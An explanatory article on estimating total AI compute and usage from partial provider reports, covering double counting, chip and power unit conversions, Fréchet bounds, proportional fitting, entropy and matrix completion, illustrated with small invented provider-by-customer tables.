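# Estimating total AI compute and usage across providers from partial reports

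## What is being counted, and who sees which part

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. Training a model (fitting it to data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) both use computing power, or compute. Nvidia and a few other companies design and sell the chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy a large part of them and rent many out. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models largely on rented chips, and many other firms build products on those models. Each firm keeps records of its own customers, mainly for billing, but publishes few of those records. Nobody records the total, so anyone who wants to know how much AI compute exists, or how much people use it, has to estimate it from partial reports.

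Forecasters need that total as a denominator. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fast enough to raise their share by a third each year, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years, and before long their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips. Regulators worry that a customer can spread one large job over several clouds so that no single cloud notices it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore proposes that cloud providers share information with one another and report each customer's compute twice a year to the US export-control agency or to auditors. Energy planners need to know how much power data centres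 could draw. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW) including cooling, compared with a peak demand of 11 GW in New York City. Companies that report the emissions from their own use of AI also have a stake, because they lack their suppliers' figures on energy and hardware, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) points out.

### A table that nobody holds

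The problem is easiest to picture as a table. Each row is a provider, meaning any firm that supplies computing power or access to AI models. Each column is a customer. Each cell holds the compute that one provider supplies to one customer over some period, or the number of tokens (the small units of text in which developers measure and bill usage). With invented numbers:

| | Customer X | Customer Y | Customer Z | Provider's total |
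|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Provider B | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Provider C | 15 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Customer's total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Provider A sees only its own row, so it knows that customer X bought 40 units from it but not that X bought another 20 elsewhere. X could in principle add up its own column, but in practice many customers struggle to. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 81% of whom said their firms used three or more families of models. Each developer gives these firms a separate console with its own definitions of usage, so no single console shows the column total.

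The sums at the edges of the table are its marginal totals, written *r*ᵢ for provider *i* and *c*ⱼ for customer *j*. The grand total *T* is the sum of all the *r*ᵢ, and also the sum of all the *c*ⱼ, so it can be found without knowing the cells. The provider totals of 50, 30 and 20 add up to 100 however the providers divide their compute among X, Y and Z. This method works only if every provider's total is available and no two providers include the same compute. Most of the difficulty in practice comes from one of these conditions failing.

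### One request and the records it leaves

When a lawyer asks a contract-review application to summarise a lease, the firm behind the application records the lawyer's account, the time and the charge. The firm may pass the request to a gateway, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many developers' models through one connection. *State of AI* (2026), a study of billions of OpenRouter's log entries, reports that OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the provider that ran it, the number of tokens and some measures of performance for each request. The researchers had no access to the text of the requests. A gateway's log is about as detailed as usage data gets, but it covers only the traffic that passes through the gateway and contains no information about chips.

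The developer whose model answers the request counts the tokens again, because it bills by the token. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that leading developers probably also track their compute closely to control costs and plan, and that sorting it by purpose (training, experiments, inference for their own staff, and inference for customers) would be harder.

The cloud provider that rents chips to the developer records the customer's identity, the hardware ordered, the hours of use, and the cluster's power draw and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compiled this list from conversations with cloud companies and from their privacy policies. Some cloud companies also record how busy each chip is, but they normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data. The billing records are the strongest evidence, because customers can fake many details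 of identity but can hardly alter the hours that a machine ran for them. The cloud company could not learn about the lawyer, the application or the tokens from any of these records.

The owner of the chips may be yet another firm. Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database. The smaller company's books then show a lease to Microsoft but not Microsoft's rentals to its customers.

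The chip seller, at the far end of the supply chain, has firm figures only for the companies that buy from it directly. In its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) attributes 21%, 17% and 16% of its $81.6 billion revenue to three direct customers. Direct customers include distributors and server assemblers as well as cloud companies. NVIDIA estimates revenue from the firms that buy through them, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It says only that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributes a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very likely OpenAI.

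Sometimes one company handles the whole request. When someone asks Gemini a question in Google's own app, Google runs the app, develops the model, provides the cloud and owns the chips. This means researchers don't risk counting the same request several times from different firms' reports, but they also have no invoices between Google and another firm to use as a check.

### How the same work gets counted twice

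If the lawyer's request took 3,000 tokens, the application, the gateway and the developer can each truthfully report 3,000. Someone who adds the three reports gets 9,000. Adding up reports from only one layer of the chain avoids this triple counting.

Compute can be counted by owner or by user, and Epoch AI does each in a separate series. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the owner series counts them in the cloud company's total, while the user series assigns them to the developer. The user series also subtracts the chips Google rents to others from the total for Google's AI lab. Figures can be added within either series, but combining the two can double-count chips. For example, adding all the chips Google owns to all the chips Anthropic uses counts the chips Anthropic rents from Google twice.

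The two layers fit together through a simple identity. For any firm,

compute available = compute owned + compute rented in − compute rented out.

In a sum over all firms, each rental is added once for the firm renting the chips and subtracted once for the firm renting them out, so the total available equals the total owned. This holds even when firms lease to each other in complicated ways. In 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to rent a whole data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic and another 110,000 chips to Google, which itself rents chips to Anthropic. The rentals no longer cancel if one side of a lease is missing from the data or the two sides measure it differently.

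Accounting conventions can make developers' figures cover different things. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute. A sum of the two developers' figures from that period therefore includes this work for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks including or excluding this work may change its estimate for each developer by around 10–25%.

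Adding up providers' user counts can count the same person more than once, even if all the counts come from the same layer. A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini in the same week is correctly counted as an active user of each. Only data that track a person's use across products, such as survey responses, can show the overlap.

### Chips sold, capacity, compute used and usage

Reports about "AI compute" may refer to any of four quantities, and each conversion from one to another needs extra information.

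**Chips sold.** Chips differ widely in speed, so researchers convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak rate of an Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip peaks at 1,299 trillion and so counts as 0.66 H100e, while Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The conversion relies on published specifications, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of future AI progress, instead multiplies a chip's rate by the number of bits it works on and sets one H100 at about 15,800. Since 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the two definitions agree for any chip whose speed doubles when the number of bits halves, as is usual.

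**Capacity installed.** A chip may sit unused for weeks or months after delivery. When sales grow fast, this deployment lag puts installed capacity well below total sales. Epoch AI estimates that, of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the typical lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two.

Companies often state capacity in gigawatts instead, which can refer to the power of the main chips, the servers, all the IT equipment, or the whole building. IT power covers the computing equipment alone. For systems built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its main chips, all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole building at its peak needs 1.4 times the IT power. Together, these factors multiply to 2.44, so misreading an unlabeled gigawatt figure could cause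 an error of more than a factor of two. Converting IT power to H100e also requires knowing which chips are used. At the wattages in Epoch AI's model, one gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s.

**Compute used.** Capacity is a rate that the chips could reach. The work they actually do is an amount, which researchers measure in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the standard formula:

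FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days on 8-bit numbers perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 30% about 1.5 × 10²⁴. With 16-bit numbers, the peak rate halves and so do both results. The owner of the chips may have data on utilisation and number format, but an outsider has to assume both. Power readings are only a partial substitute, because a chip can draw a good deal of power while achieving a modest share of its peak rate. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average.

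The vocabulary is also confusing. When Epoch AI estimates the compute that developers "use", it means the capacity available to them, some of which may be idle, and it does not model utilisation. Heim and colleagues use "compute budget" for the available capacity and "compute consumed" for the amount actually used.

**Usage.** Tokens, requests and active users measure how much people and programs use the models. An active user is a person or account that uses a product at least once in a stated period, usually a day, a week or a month, so the count depends on the period chosen. Converting tokens to FLOP requires each model's compute per token, which developers of closed models rarely publish. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, found that none of the providers it covered disclosed the compute or energy behind its closed model. Old conversion factors are a poor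 substitute because efficiency can change quickly. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes Google's report that the energy used per Gemini prompt fell 47-fold in one year, so multiplying this year's prompts by last year's energy figure would greatly overestimate the total. Such rapid change also means that token counts can grow much faster than the compute behind them.

### When a provider is missing

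Only a handful of video services have published even rough counts of what they generate, according to *Measured from the feed*, and the available evidence covers periods that don't match. Similar gaps are normal for other kinds of AI. Adding up the providers that do report gives a lower bound, because it counts everyone else as zero. A better total needs an estimate for the providers that don't report.

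Suppose that provider C in the table above publishes nothing, while A and B report 50 and 30. We can estimate C's figure by subtracting theirs from an outside total. If chip sales show that the total is 100, C must account for 20. But any error in the total carries over in full to the estimate for C. If the true total is between 90 and 110, C's figure is between 10 and 30, so an uncertainty of ±10% in the total becomes ±50% in the estimate for C.

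A sample of customers can also supply the number. If the sampled customers get a fifth of their compute from C, then A and B's combined 80 is the other four-fifths, and the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The estimate depends on how representative the sample is. If C's customers are over-represented, so that the sampled share is 30%, the estimated total rises to 114 and C's part to 34.

If neither is available, a researcher can model C from indirect evidence, such as the power capacity of its data centres or the money its customers spend. This requires no disclosure from C, but the researcher must assume which chips each megawatt powers, or what C's customers pay per hour for each chip.

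## What row and column totals can determine

Even if every provider and every customer published its total, the individual cells of the table would still be unknown, and some questions depend on them. A regulator needs a single cell to learn how much compute one customer rents from one cloud, and an analyst needs one to correct a sum that counts a lease between two firms twice.

In a new invented example, providers A, B and C supply 60, 30 and 10 units of compute, and customers X, Y and Z use 50, 30 and 20.

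### The range for each cell

The A–X cell cannot exceed 50, because X uses only 50 units in all. It cannot fall below 10 either: Y and Z together use 50 units, so at least 10 of A's 60 must go to X. The same reasoning gives limits for the cell *x*ᵢⱼ of any provider *i* and customer *j*:

max(0, *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ − *T*) ≤ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ min(*r*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ).

The lower limit is the provider's total minus everything the other customers could absorb. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Uhler and Richards (2017), in *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables*, prove them and extend them to tables with more dimensions, which could be provider, customer and quarter. In the example they give these ranges:

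| | X | Y | Z | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–50 | 0–30 | 0–20 | 60 |
| B | 0–30 | 0–30 | 0–20 | 30 |
| C | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 10 |
| Customer's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

Eight of the nine ranges start at zero. A lower limit is above zero only if the provider's and customer's shares of the total add up to more than 100%. So in a market of many mid-sized firms, totals alone never prove that a particular provider serves a particular customer.

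No sharper limits are possible without more information, because tables exist at both ends of each range. Here is one in which A–X is 50:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

And here is one in which it is 10:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
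| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

If the first table is true, A's records show all of X's compute. If the second is true, X has spread its work over three clouds, and the provider that supplies the most has records of only 30 of the 50 units. Regulators worry about this second case, and the totals cannot rule it out.

Row and column totals leave more cells undetermined as the table grows. Three rows and three columns give six totals, one of which follows from the other five, so four of the nine cells are free. As Barvinok (2008) notes in *What does a random contingency table look like?*, a table with *m* rows and *n* columns has (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) free cells. With 10 providers and 50 customers, 441 of the 500 cells are free.

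The ranges also depend on one another. Once A–X is 50, A–Y can be at most 10. *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* describes a way to generate complete tables that accounts for this dependence by drawing one cell at random between its bounds, recomputing the bounds for the next cell, and continuing until the table is full. Repeating the procedure produces many possible tables instead of one estimate, though how often each table appears depends on the rule for drawing cells.

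### Proportional fitting

Most users want a single table. The usual way to get one is proportional fitting:

1. Choose a starting table, with a positive number in every cell that might hold something.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number brings its sum to the provider's known total.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number brings its sum to the customer's known total. This usually disturbs the row sums.
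4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both match closely enough.

Kruithof introduced the procedure in 1937 to estimate telephone traffic between exchanges, according to *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (Brossard and Leuridan, 2016). Others reinvented it several times. Economists call it RAS, the name Richard Stone gave it in 1962 when he used it to build tables of the British economy. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) reports that other fields call it iterative proportional fitting, biproportional fitting or, most often, Sinkhorn's algorithm.

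An analyst who knows nothing beyond the totals can start with a 1 in every cell. Each row then sums to 3. Step 2 multiplies A's row by 20, B's by 10 and C's by 3⅓, which puts 20 in each of A's cells, 10 in each of B's and 3⅓ in each of C's. Every column now sums to 33⅓, so step 3 multiplies the columns by 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
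| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The rows still match their totals, so the procedure stops after one round. Each cell equals *r*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ ÷ *T*. For example, cell A–X is 60 × 50 ÷ 100 = 30. Every customer therefore buys from A, B and C in the same proportions, 60:30:10.

### Why this is the maximum-entropy answer

Entropy measures how evenly a table spreads its units. If *p*ᵢⱼ is a cell's share of the total, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ. Barvinok credits I. J. Good with observing in 1963 that row × column ÷ total has the highest entropy of all tables with the same totals. This is because a table's entropy cannot exceed the entropy of its row shares plus the entropy of its column shares, and equals that sum only if each cell's share is the product of its row's share and its column's share. In the example, the totals fix the sum at 1.93, while the two extreme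 tables above have entropies of 1.36 and 1.50.

A table has higher entropy when more arrangements of individual units produce it. If 100 distinct units of compute are placed into the nine cells one at a time, about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as many placements lead to the fitted table as to the second extreme table. On this view, the fitted table is the best guess because it can come about in the most ways. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) reviews the same problem in banking, where each bank's total lending and borrowing is public but individual loans are not. It describes the maximum-entropy choice as the one that makes the fewest assumptions about what is unknown.

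The assumption that units are allocated one at a time is weak, because customers buy AI compute in large contracts, and a single lease can cover a whole data centre. If 100 separate units are allocated at random subject to the totals, A–X has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the same compute is allocated in ten contracts of ten units, the standard deviation is about 8.

Barvinok raises a related objection, which assumes that every whole-number table with the right totals is equally likely, however many placements lead to it. In a table of 100 providers and 100 customers, the largest provider and the largest customer might each have a total of 300 units, and everyone else 100. Row total × column total ÷ grand total then puts the largest provider's sales to the largest customer at about 9 units. Barvinok's "typical table", which random tables of this kind resemble,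 has more than 58 in that cell. The two rules for counting possibilities disagree most about this cell, which is often the one of greatest interest.

The formula also fills every cell, whereas most banks lend to only a few others. *Reconstruction of Interbank Network using Ridge Entropy Maximization Model* (2020) describes an alternative, the minimum-density model, which penalises links between banks and so favours tables with few of them. In the example, at least four cells must be filled to match the totals, and only two tables match them with exactly four. A–X is 40 in one and 50 in the other, both well above the 30 from fitting.

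McDougall (1999), in *Entropy Theory and RAS are Friends*, defends the formula. If there is no evidence that customers differ in their choice of provider, a table that makes them differ would add invented differences to any model built on it. But McDougall also calls any estimate from totals alone "bound to be highly inaccurate" and advises against uses that depend on its accuracy. This view seems right for AI compute, where the 30 for A–X is a reasonable placeholder in a larger calculation but poor evidence of what A sells to X.

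### What a better starting table adds

Suppose contracts from earlier years suggest that A has a special tie to X. An analyst might put a 4 in the A–X cell of the starting table and leave the others at 1. After one round of fitting A–X is 37.5 and A's row sums to 58.9, so the procedure needs more rounds. It settles at this table:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 60 |
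| B | 9.0 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 30 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

Scaling rows and columns changes the sizes of the cells, but not how the ratio between two cells in one row compares with the same ratio in another row. A's sales to X divided by its sales to Y are four times the same ratio for B, both before and after fitting. Any information about special relationships in the fitted table therefore comes from the starting table. Of all tables with the right totals, the fitted table is the closest to the starting table, as measured by the relative entropy Σ *x*ᵢⱼ ln(*x*ᵢⱼ ÷ *s*ᵢⱼ), where *s*ᵢⱼ is the starting value, scaled so that both tables have the same sum.

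*Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* (Chang, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) identifies the statistical model that the procedure implies. In this model, each cell varies randomly around an expected value, which is the starting value times one factor for the row and one for the column. If the starting table is old, the model allows for provider A having grown and customer X having shrunk since then, but not for a change specific to A and X. A new lease of a whole data centre to one developer breaks that assumption. The fitted table will still match every total, so the match doesn't show that the cells are right. In the paper's simulations, the totals always matched, but the estimated row and column factors were further from the true ones when the starting table had a larger share of zeros.

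### The value of one disclosed cell

Now let X announce that it gets 45 units from A. A has 15 units left for Y and Z, and X has 5 left to buy from B and C. The range for A–Y shrinks from 0–30 to 0–15, and other cells tighten with it:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| B | 0–5 | 5–30 | 0–20 |
| C | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–10 |

The disclosure also shows that B supplies Y, though neither firm has mentioned this. Y uses 30 units, of which A can supply at most 15 and C at most 10, so B must supply at least 5. Such deductions get hard to follow by hand when several cells are known. A linear program can find the exact limits by treating the unknown cells as variables and computing the smallest and largest value of each that the totals allow.

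Disclosing a large cell narrows the ranges more than disclosing a small one. The widths of the nine original ranges add up to 200. Knowing that A–X is 45 cuts the sum to 105, while knowing that C–Z is 5 cuts it only to 165. Once A–X and A–Y are public, disclosing A–Z adds nothing, because anyone can calculate it from A's total.

Proportional fitting can also use a known cell. The analyst subtracts the cell's value from its row and column totals, puts a zero in its place, fits the rest of the table and adds the value back. Lenzen, Gallego and Wood (2009) call this method modified RAS in *Matrix Balancing Under Conflicting Information*. With a uniform starting table, fixing A–X at 45 lowers the estimate for A–Y from 18 to 9 and raises the estimate for B–Y from 9 to 15.75.

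Statistical offices must keep single firms' figures secret, so they have to stop readers from working those figures out from row and column totals. *The Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints* (Fischetti and Salazar, 2001) gives the example of a table of investment by activity and region with one confidential cell. If the office blanks only that cell, any reader can recover it from the totals and the other cells. The US Census Bureau (2001) therefore also hides cells that are not confidential.

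Offices may also withhold a total if it reveals too much about one firm. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) describes one test for US employment data, based on how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure. In the example, B can subtract its own 30 from the total of 100 and conclude that A supplies at most 70. That is within 17% of A's actual figure, so an office that requires a margin of 20% would not publish the total. AI compute is concentrated in a few firms, so official totals for it could easily fail such a test.

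### Totals that conflict

Independent sources rarely agree, and Lenzen and colleagues write that conflicting data are the norm for most statistical agencies. If the providers' totals add up to 100 and the customers' to 110, no table can satisfy both. Proportional fitting then alternates indefinitely between a table that sums to 100 after each row step and one that sums to 110 after each column step.

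KRAS handles conflicting figures by adjusting the totals as well as the cells. The analyst gives each total a standard deviation. When the fitting stops improving, the algorithm moves each total towards the corresponding sum in the current table, in steps proportional to that standard deviation. In the simplest example, a two-by-two table has row totals of 1 and 3, column totals of 1 and 3, and a bottom-right cell known to be 1. The known cell forces both of its neighbours to be 2, but each neighbour also belongs to a row or column that totals only 1. With equal standard deviations, KRAS changes the four totals and the known cell by 0.33 each, so the known cell comes out at 1.33. It comes out at 1.05 if its standard deviation is a tenth of the others', and at 1.83 if it is ten times theirs.

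If the providers' totals sum to 100 and the customers' to 110, and the customers' totals are four times as uncertain, this rule would give about 102. This compromise makes sense if the gap comes from random error. But if the customers' figures are higher because they count 10 units of resold compute twice, the right total is 100 and the compromise hides the mistake. Lenzen and colleagues cite a report from Denmark's statistical office that many analysts there prefer to balance tables largely by hand, because looking for the cause of a discrepancy turns up errors in the underlying data. There are few enough large AI providers to balance their figures this way too.

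### Zeros that block the fit

Multiplication never turns a zero into anything else. This is useful when an analyst is sure that two firms do no business. But suppose no one has reported a deal between A and X, and the analyst enters a zero for that reason alone. A now has to place 60 units with Y and Z, which use only 50. The fitting ends up alternating between two tables:

| | A–Y | A–Z | B–X | C–X | Sum of A's row | Sum of X's column |
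|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each row step | 36 | 24 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| After each column step | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |

Brossard and Leuridan show that this failure occurs exactly when some group of providers has a larger combined total than all the customers with whom they have nonzero entries in the starting table. If the two sums are equal, the procedure converges, but it can be slow. In one of their two-by-two examples, a cell that should be zero still holds 1% of the total after 49 steps.

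Baradat and Ventre (2022), in *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, show that multiplying each pair of matching cells in the two alternating tables and taking the square root solves a relaxed problem, in which deviations from the totals are allowed but heavily penalized. For A–Y, this gives √(36 × 30), or about 33. However, the resulting table still has a zero at A–X, even though the Fréchet bounds have already shown that A–X is at least 10.

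In this case it is better to repair the starting table. A common fix replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, which allows relationships that may not exist. Chang and colleagues instead find the group of rows that blocks the fit and add as few new entries as possible. For one hour of data on visits in Richmond, Virginia, they added 2 entries, while the common fix added about 10 million. In the example, a single positive entry at A–X is enough. If the totals are sound, a failed fit means there must be a deal that nobody has reported.

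### Ranges and missing totals

Outside estimates of compute usually have a margin of error. If each of the six totals could be 10% higher or lower, the range for A–X widens from 10–50 to 1–55. The upper limit rises by only 5 units, but the lower limit falls almost to zero because it is a difference between large numbers whose errors add up. The totals then no longer show that A is a substantial supplier of X.

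Plain proportional fitting needs a single figure for each total. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) describes a version that accepts intervals. It looks for the table closest in entropy to the starting table, with each row and column sum inside its interval.

A missing total is a more serious gap. If only C's total is missing, subtracting the other providers' totals from the customers' combined total gives C's 10 units. But customers' totals are rarely complete. Suppose Z's total is also missing. The known providers' totals add up to 90 and the known customers' to 80, so Z must use 10 units more than C supplies, but C could supply 10 units or 1,000. The grand total, *T*, is at least 90 and has no upper limit. A–X also no longer has a guaranteed minimum above zero, because that minimum is 110 − *T* and *T* could be 110 or more.

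Maximizing entropy cannot determine the true total. *Analytical Forms for Most Likely Matrices Derived from Incomplete Information* (2011) examines the case in which only upper limits on the row and column sums are available. In the most likely table, either every row or every column reaches its limit, so the total is as large as the limits permit. The method produces larger totals regardless of the true one because more units can be arranged in more ways, and it gives no estimate without an upper limit.

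Some balancing methods accept unknown totals. *Comparing Penalty Functions in Balancing and Disaggregating Social Accounting Matrices* (Britz, 2021) reviews three that penalise departures from prior estimates, but the size they give for a missing row depends on those estimates. An analyst without a good prior has to take the grand total *T* from another source, such as chip sales, and any error in *T* then affects every fitted cell. For example, with A's and X's totals unchanged, the formula gives 30 for A–X when *T* is 100 and 20 when *T* is 150.

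## Matrix completion, and tests on tables whose contents are known

Matrix completion estimates the missing cells of a table from the cells that firms have disclosed. Unlike proportional fitting, which works from the row and column totals, it needs no totals. If it worked for AI compute, an analyst could add up the completed table to get the grand total, which proportional fitting has to take from another source.

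Film recommendations are the best-known application. Netflix has a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly empty because users rate few films. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) cites the common belief that only a few factors shape a person's taste. If so, each user's row is a mixture of a few typical rows, and a few ratings may be enough to work out the mixture. The equivalent assumption for compute is that customers fall into a few types, each with its own usual mix of providers.

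The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns in it. In a rank-one table, each cell is a number for the provider times a number for the customer, so all customers buy from the providers in the same proportions. Proportional fitting from a uniform start always produces a rank-one table. A rank-two table is the sum of two rank-one tables, perhaps one for developers that train models and one for firms that only run them.

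### Completing a table by hand

Suppose provider A discloses its sales to all three customers, B discloses only its sales to Y, and C only its sales to X:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| B | ? | 9 | ? |
| C | 5 | ? | ? |

If the table has rank one, each firm's row is a fixed multiple of A's. B sells half as much to Y as A does, so it must also sell 15 to X and 6 to Z. C sells a sixth as much to X as A does, so it must sell 3 to Y and 2 to Z. The nine cells add up to 100, although no firm has published a total.

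Errors in the disclosed figures compound. B–X is 9 × 30 ÷ 18, so if each of those three figures is off by up to 10%, B–X could be anywhere from 11 to 20.

*A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Király and Tomioka, 2012) shows that the position of the known cells matters as much as their number. Suppose the five disclosed cells are instead A–X, A–Z, C–X, C–Z and B–Y, with the same values as before. B's only known sale is to Y, and Y's only known purchase is from B, so no disclosed cell links either firm to the rest of the table. A rank-one table can then fit the disclosed cells with B–X at 15 and a grand total of 100, or with B–X at 100 and a grand total of about 201.

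Each known cell can be drawn as a line between a provider and a customer. A rank-one table without zeros has a unique completion exactly when these lines join all the firms into a single network. This takes at least 5 known cells for three providers and three customers, and at least 59 for 10 providers and 50 customers.

A provider that publishes no figures has an empty row in the table. Candès and Recht point out that no method can recover such a row from the other cells. Matrix completion therefore cannot fill this gap, the most common in AI reporting, and the analyst has to return to subtracting the known figures from an outside total.

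Completing a table of higher rank requires more known cells. Király and Tomioka show that a table of rank *r* with *m* rows and *n* columns requires at least *r*(*m* + *n* − *r*) known cells, with at least *r* in every row and every column. For a three-by-three table of rank two, the minimum is eight of the nine cells. For 10 providers and 50 customers, it is 116 of the 500 cells at rank two and 171 at rank three.

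### How many random cells are enough

Analysts seldom know the rank in advance. They could look for the lowest-rank table that agrees with the known cells, but Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, considered that search impractical for tables with ten or more rows. Candès and Recht studied the easier problem of minimising the table's nuclear norm. Any table can be split into rank-one tables with unrelated (orthogonal) patterns, each with a size called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Minimising this sum is a convex problem, so a computer cannot get stuck at a false minimum. For the table completed by hand above, it gives the same answer.

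Candès and Recht proved that this procedure recovers every cell of most *n* × *n* tables of low rank *r*, with very high probability, from

*C* × *n*^1.2 × *r* × log *n*

cells chosen uniformly at random, where *C* is a constant. For a table with millions of rows and columns, this is a tiny fraction of the cells. Candès and Tao then showed how little room there was to improve on it. No method can succeed with fewer than 2*nr* − *r*² cells, because it takes that many independent numbers to describe the table. With random placement the minimum rises to about *nr* log *n*, since a smaller sample would probably miss some row or column entirely. Nuclear-norm minimisation needs only *nr* times a power of log *n*, which is close to the limit for any method.

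Tables of AI compute are too small to benefit much from matrix completion. In a rank-one table of 10 providers and 50 customers, 59 cells are enough if they are in the right places, but 59 random cells would leave about 14 customers with no known cell. Even 160 random cells would leave one on average. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) bounds the number of random cells sufficient for recovery, with an explicit constant of 32. For a 10 × 10 table of rank one, the bound is more than 5,700 cells even in the best case, though the table has only 100. The bound exceeds the number of cells until a square table has about 5,500 rows. Recht's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller tables may still be recoverable, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

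### Dominant customers and exclusive contracts

The theorems also require the contents of the table to be spread out. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a single nonzero cell. An analyst who sees a random 90% of its cells has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros. *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) considers a table with all its contents in one row, where even 95% of the cells are too few to recover the table.

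Coherence measures this concentration. For the providers in a rank-one table, it is the number of providers times the largest provider's squared total, divided by the sum of the squared totals. It equals 1 if all providers are the same size and reaches its maximum, the number of providers, if one provider supplies everything. With totals of 60, 30 and 10, it is 2.35 out of a possible 3. A few firms dominate AI compute, so a table of AI compute is likely to have high coherence.

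High concentration can make nuclear-norm minimisation badly wrong even when the true table has rank one. For example, if providers A and B serve customers X and Y, and A–Y and B–X are known to be 10 and B–Y is known to be 5, then A–X must be 20 for the table to have rank one. But the nuclear norm is 25 when A–X is 20 and only 20 when A–X is 5, so minimising it gives 5, which underestimates the largest deal in the table by a factor of four.

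Exclusive contracts undermine the low-rank assumption. If ten providers each served one customer that bought nowhere else, the table would have rank ten, and no cell would help to predict another. Real compute markets are less extreme, but an analyst still could not infer the lease of a whole data centre, such as SpaceX's to Anthropic, from other firms' purchases. If somebody has announced such a contract, the analyst can subtract it and complete the rest of the table.

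### When firms choose what to disclose

Most of the theory assumes that every cell has the same chance of being known. But firms choose which deals to announce, and large deals are more newsworthy than small ones. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) describes the same problem in recommendations. People tend to rate what they like, so a method that treats their ratings as a random sample overestimates how much they would like the items they haven't rated.

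The usual correction is to weight each known cell by one over its chance of disclosure. For example, 10 contracts of 40 units and 40 contracts of 5 units total 600 units. If firms announce 80% of the large contracts and 20% of the small ones, eight of each become public. The average announced contract is 22.5 units, and multiplying by 50 contracts gives 1,125, almost twice the true total. Weighting counts each announced large contract as 1.25 contracts and each small one as 5, which gives the correct total of 400 + 200 = 600. In matrix completion, the same weights apply to the errors on the known cells, so that the fitted table does not follow the kinds of cells disclosed more often too closely.

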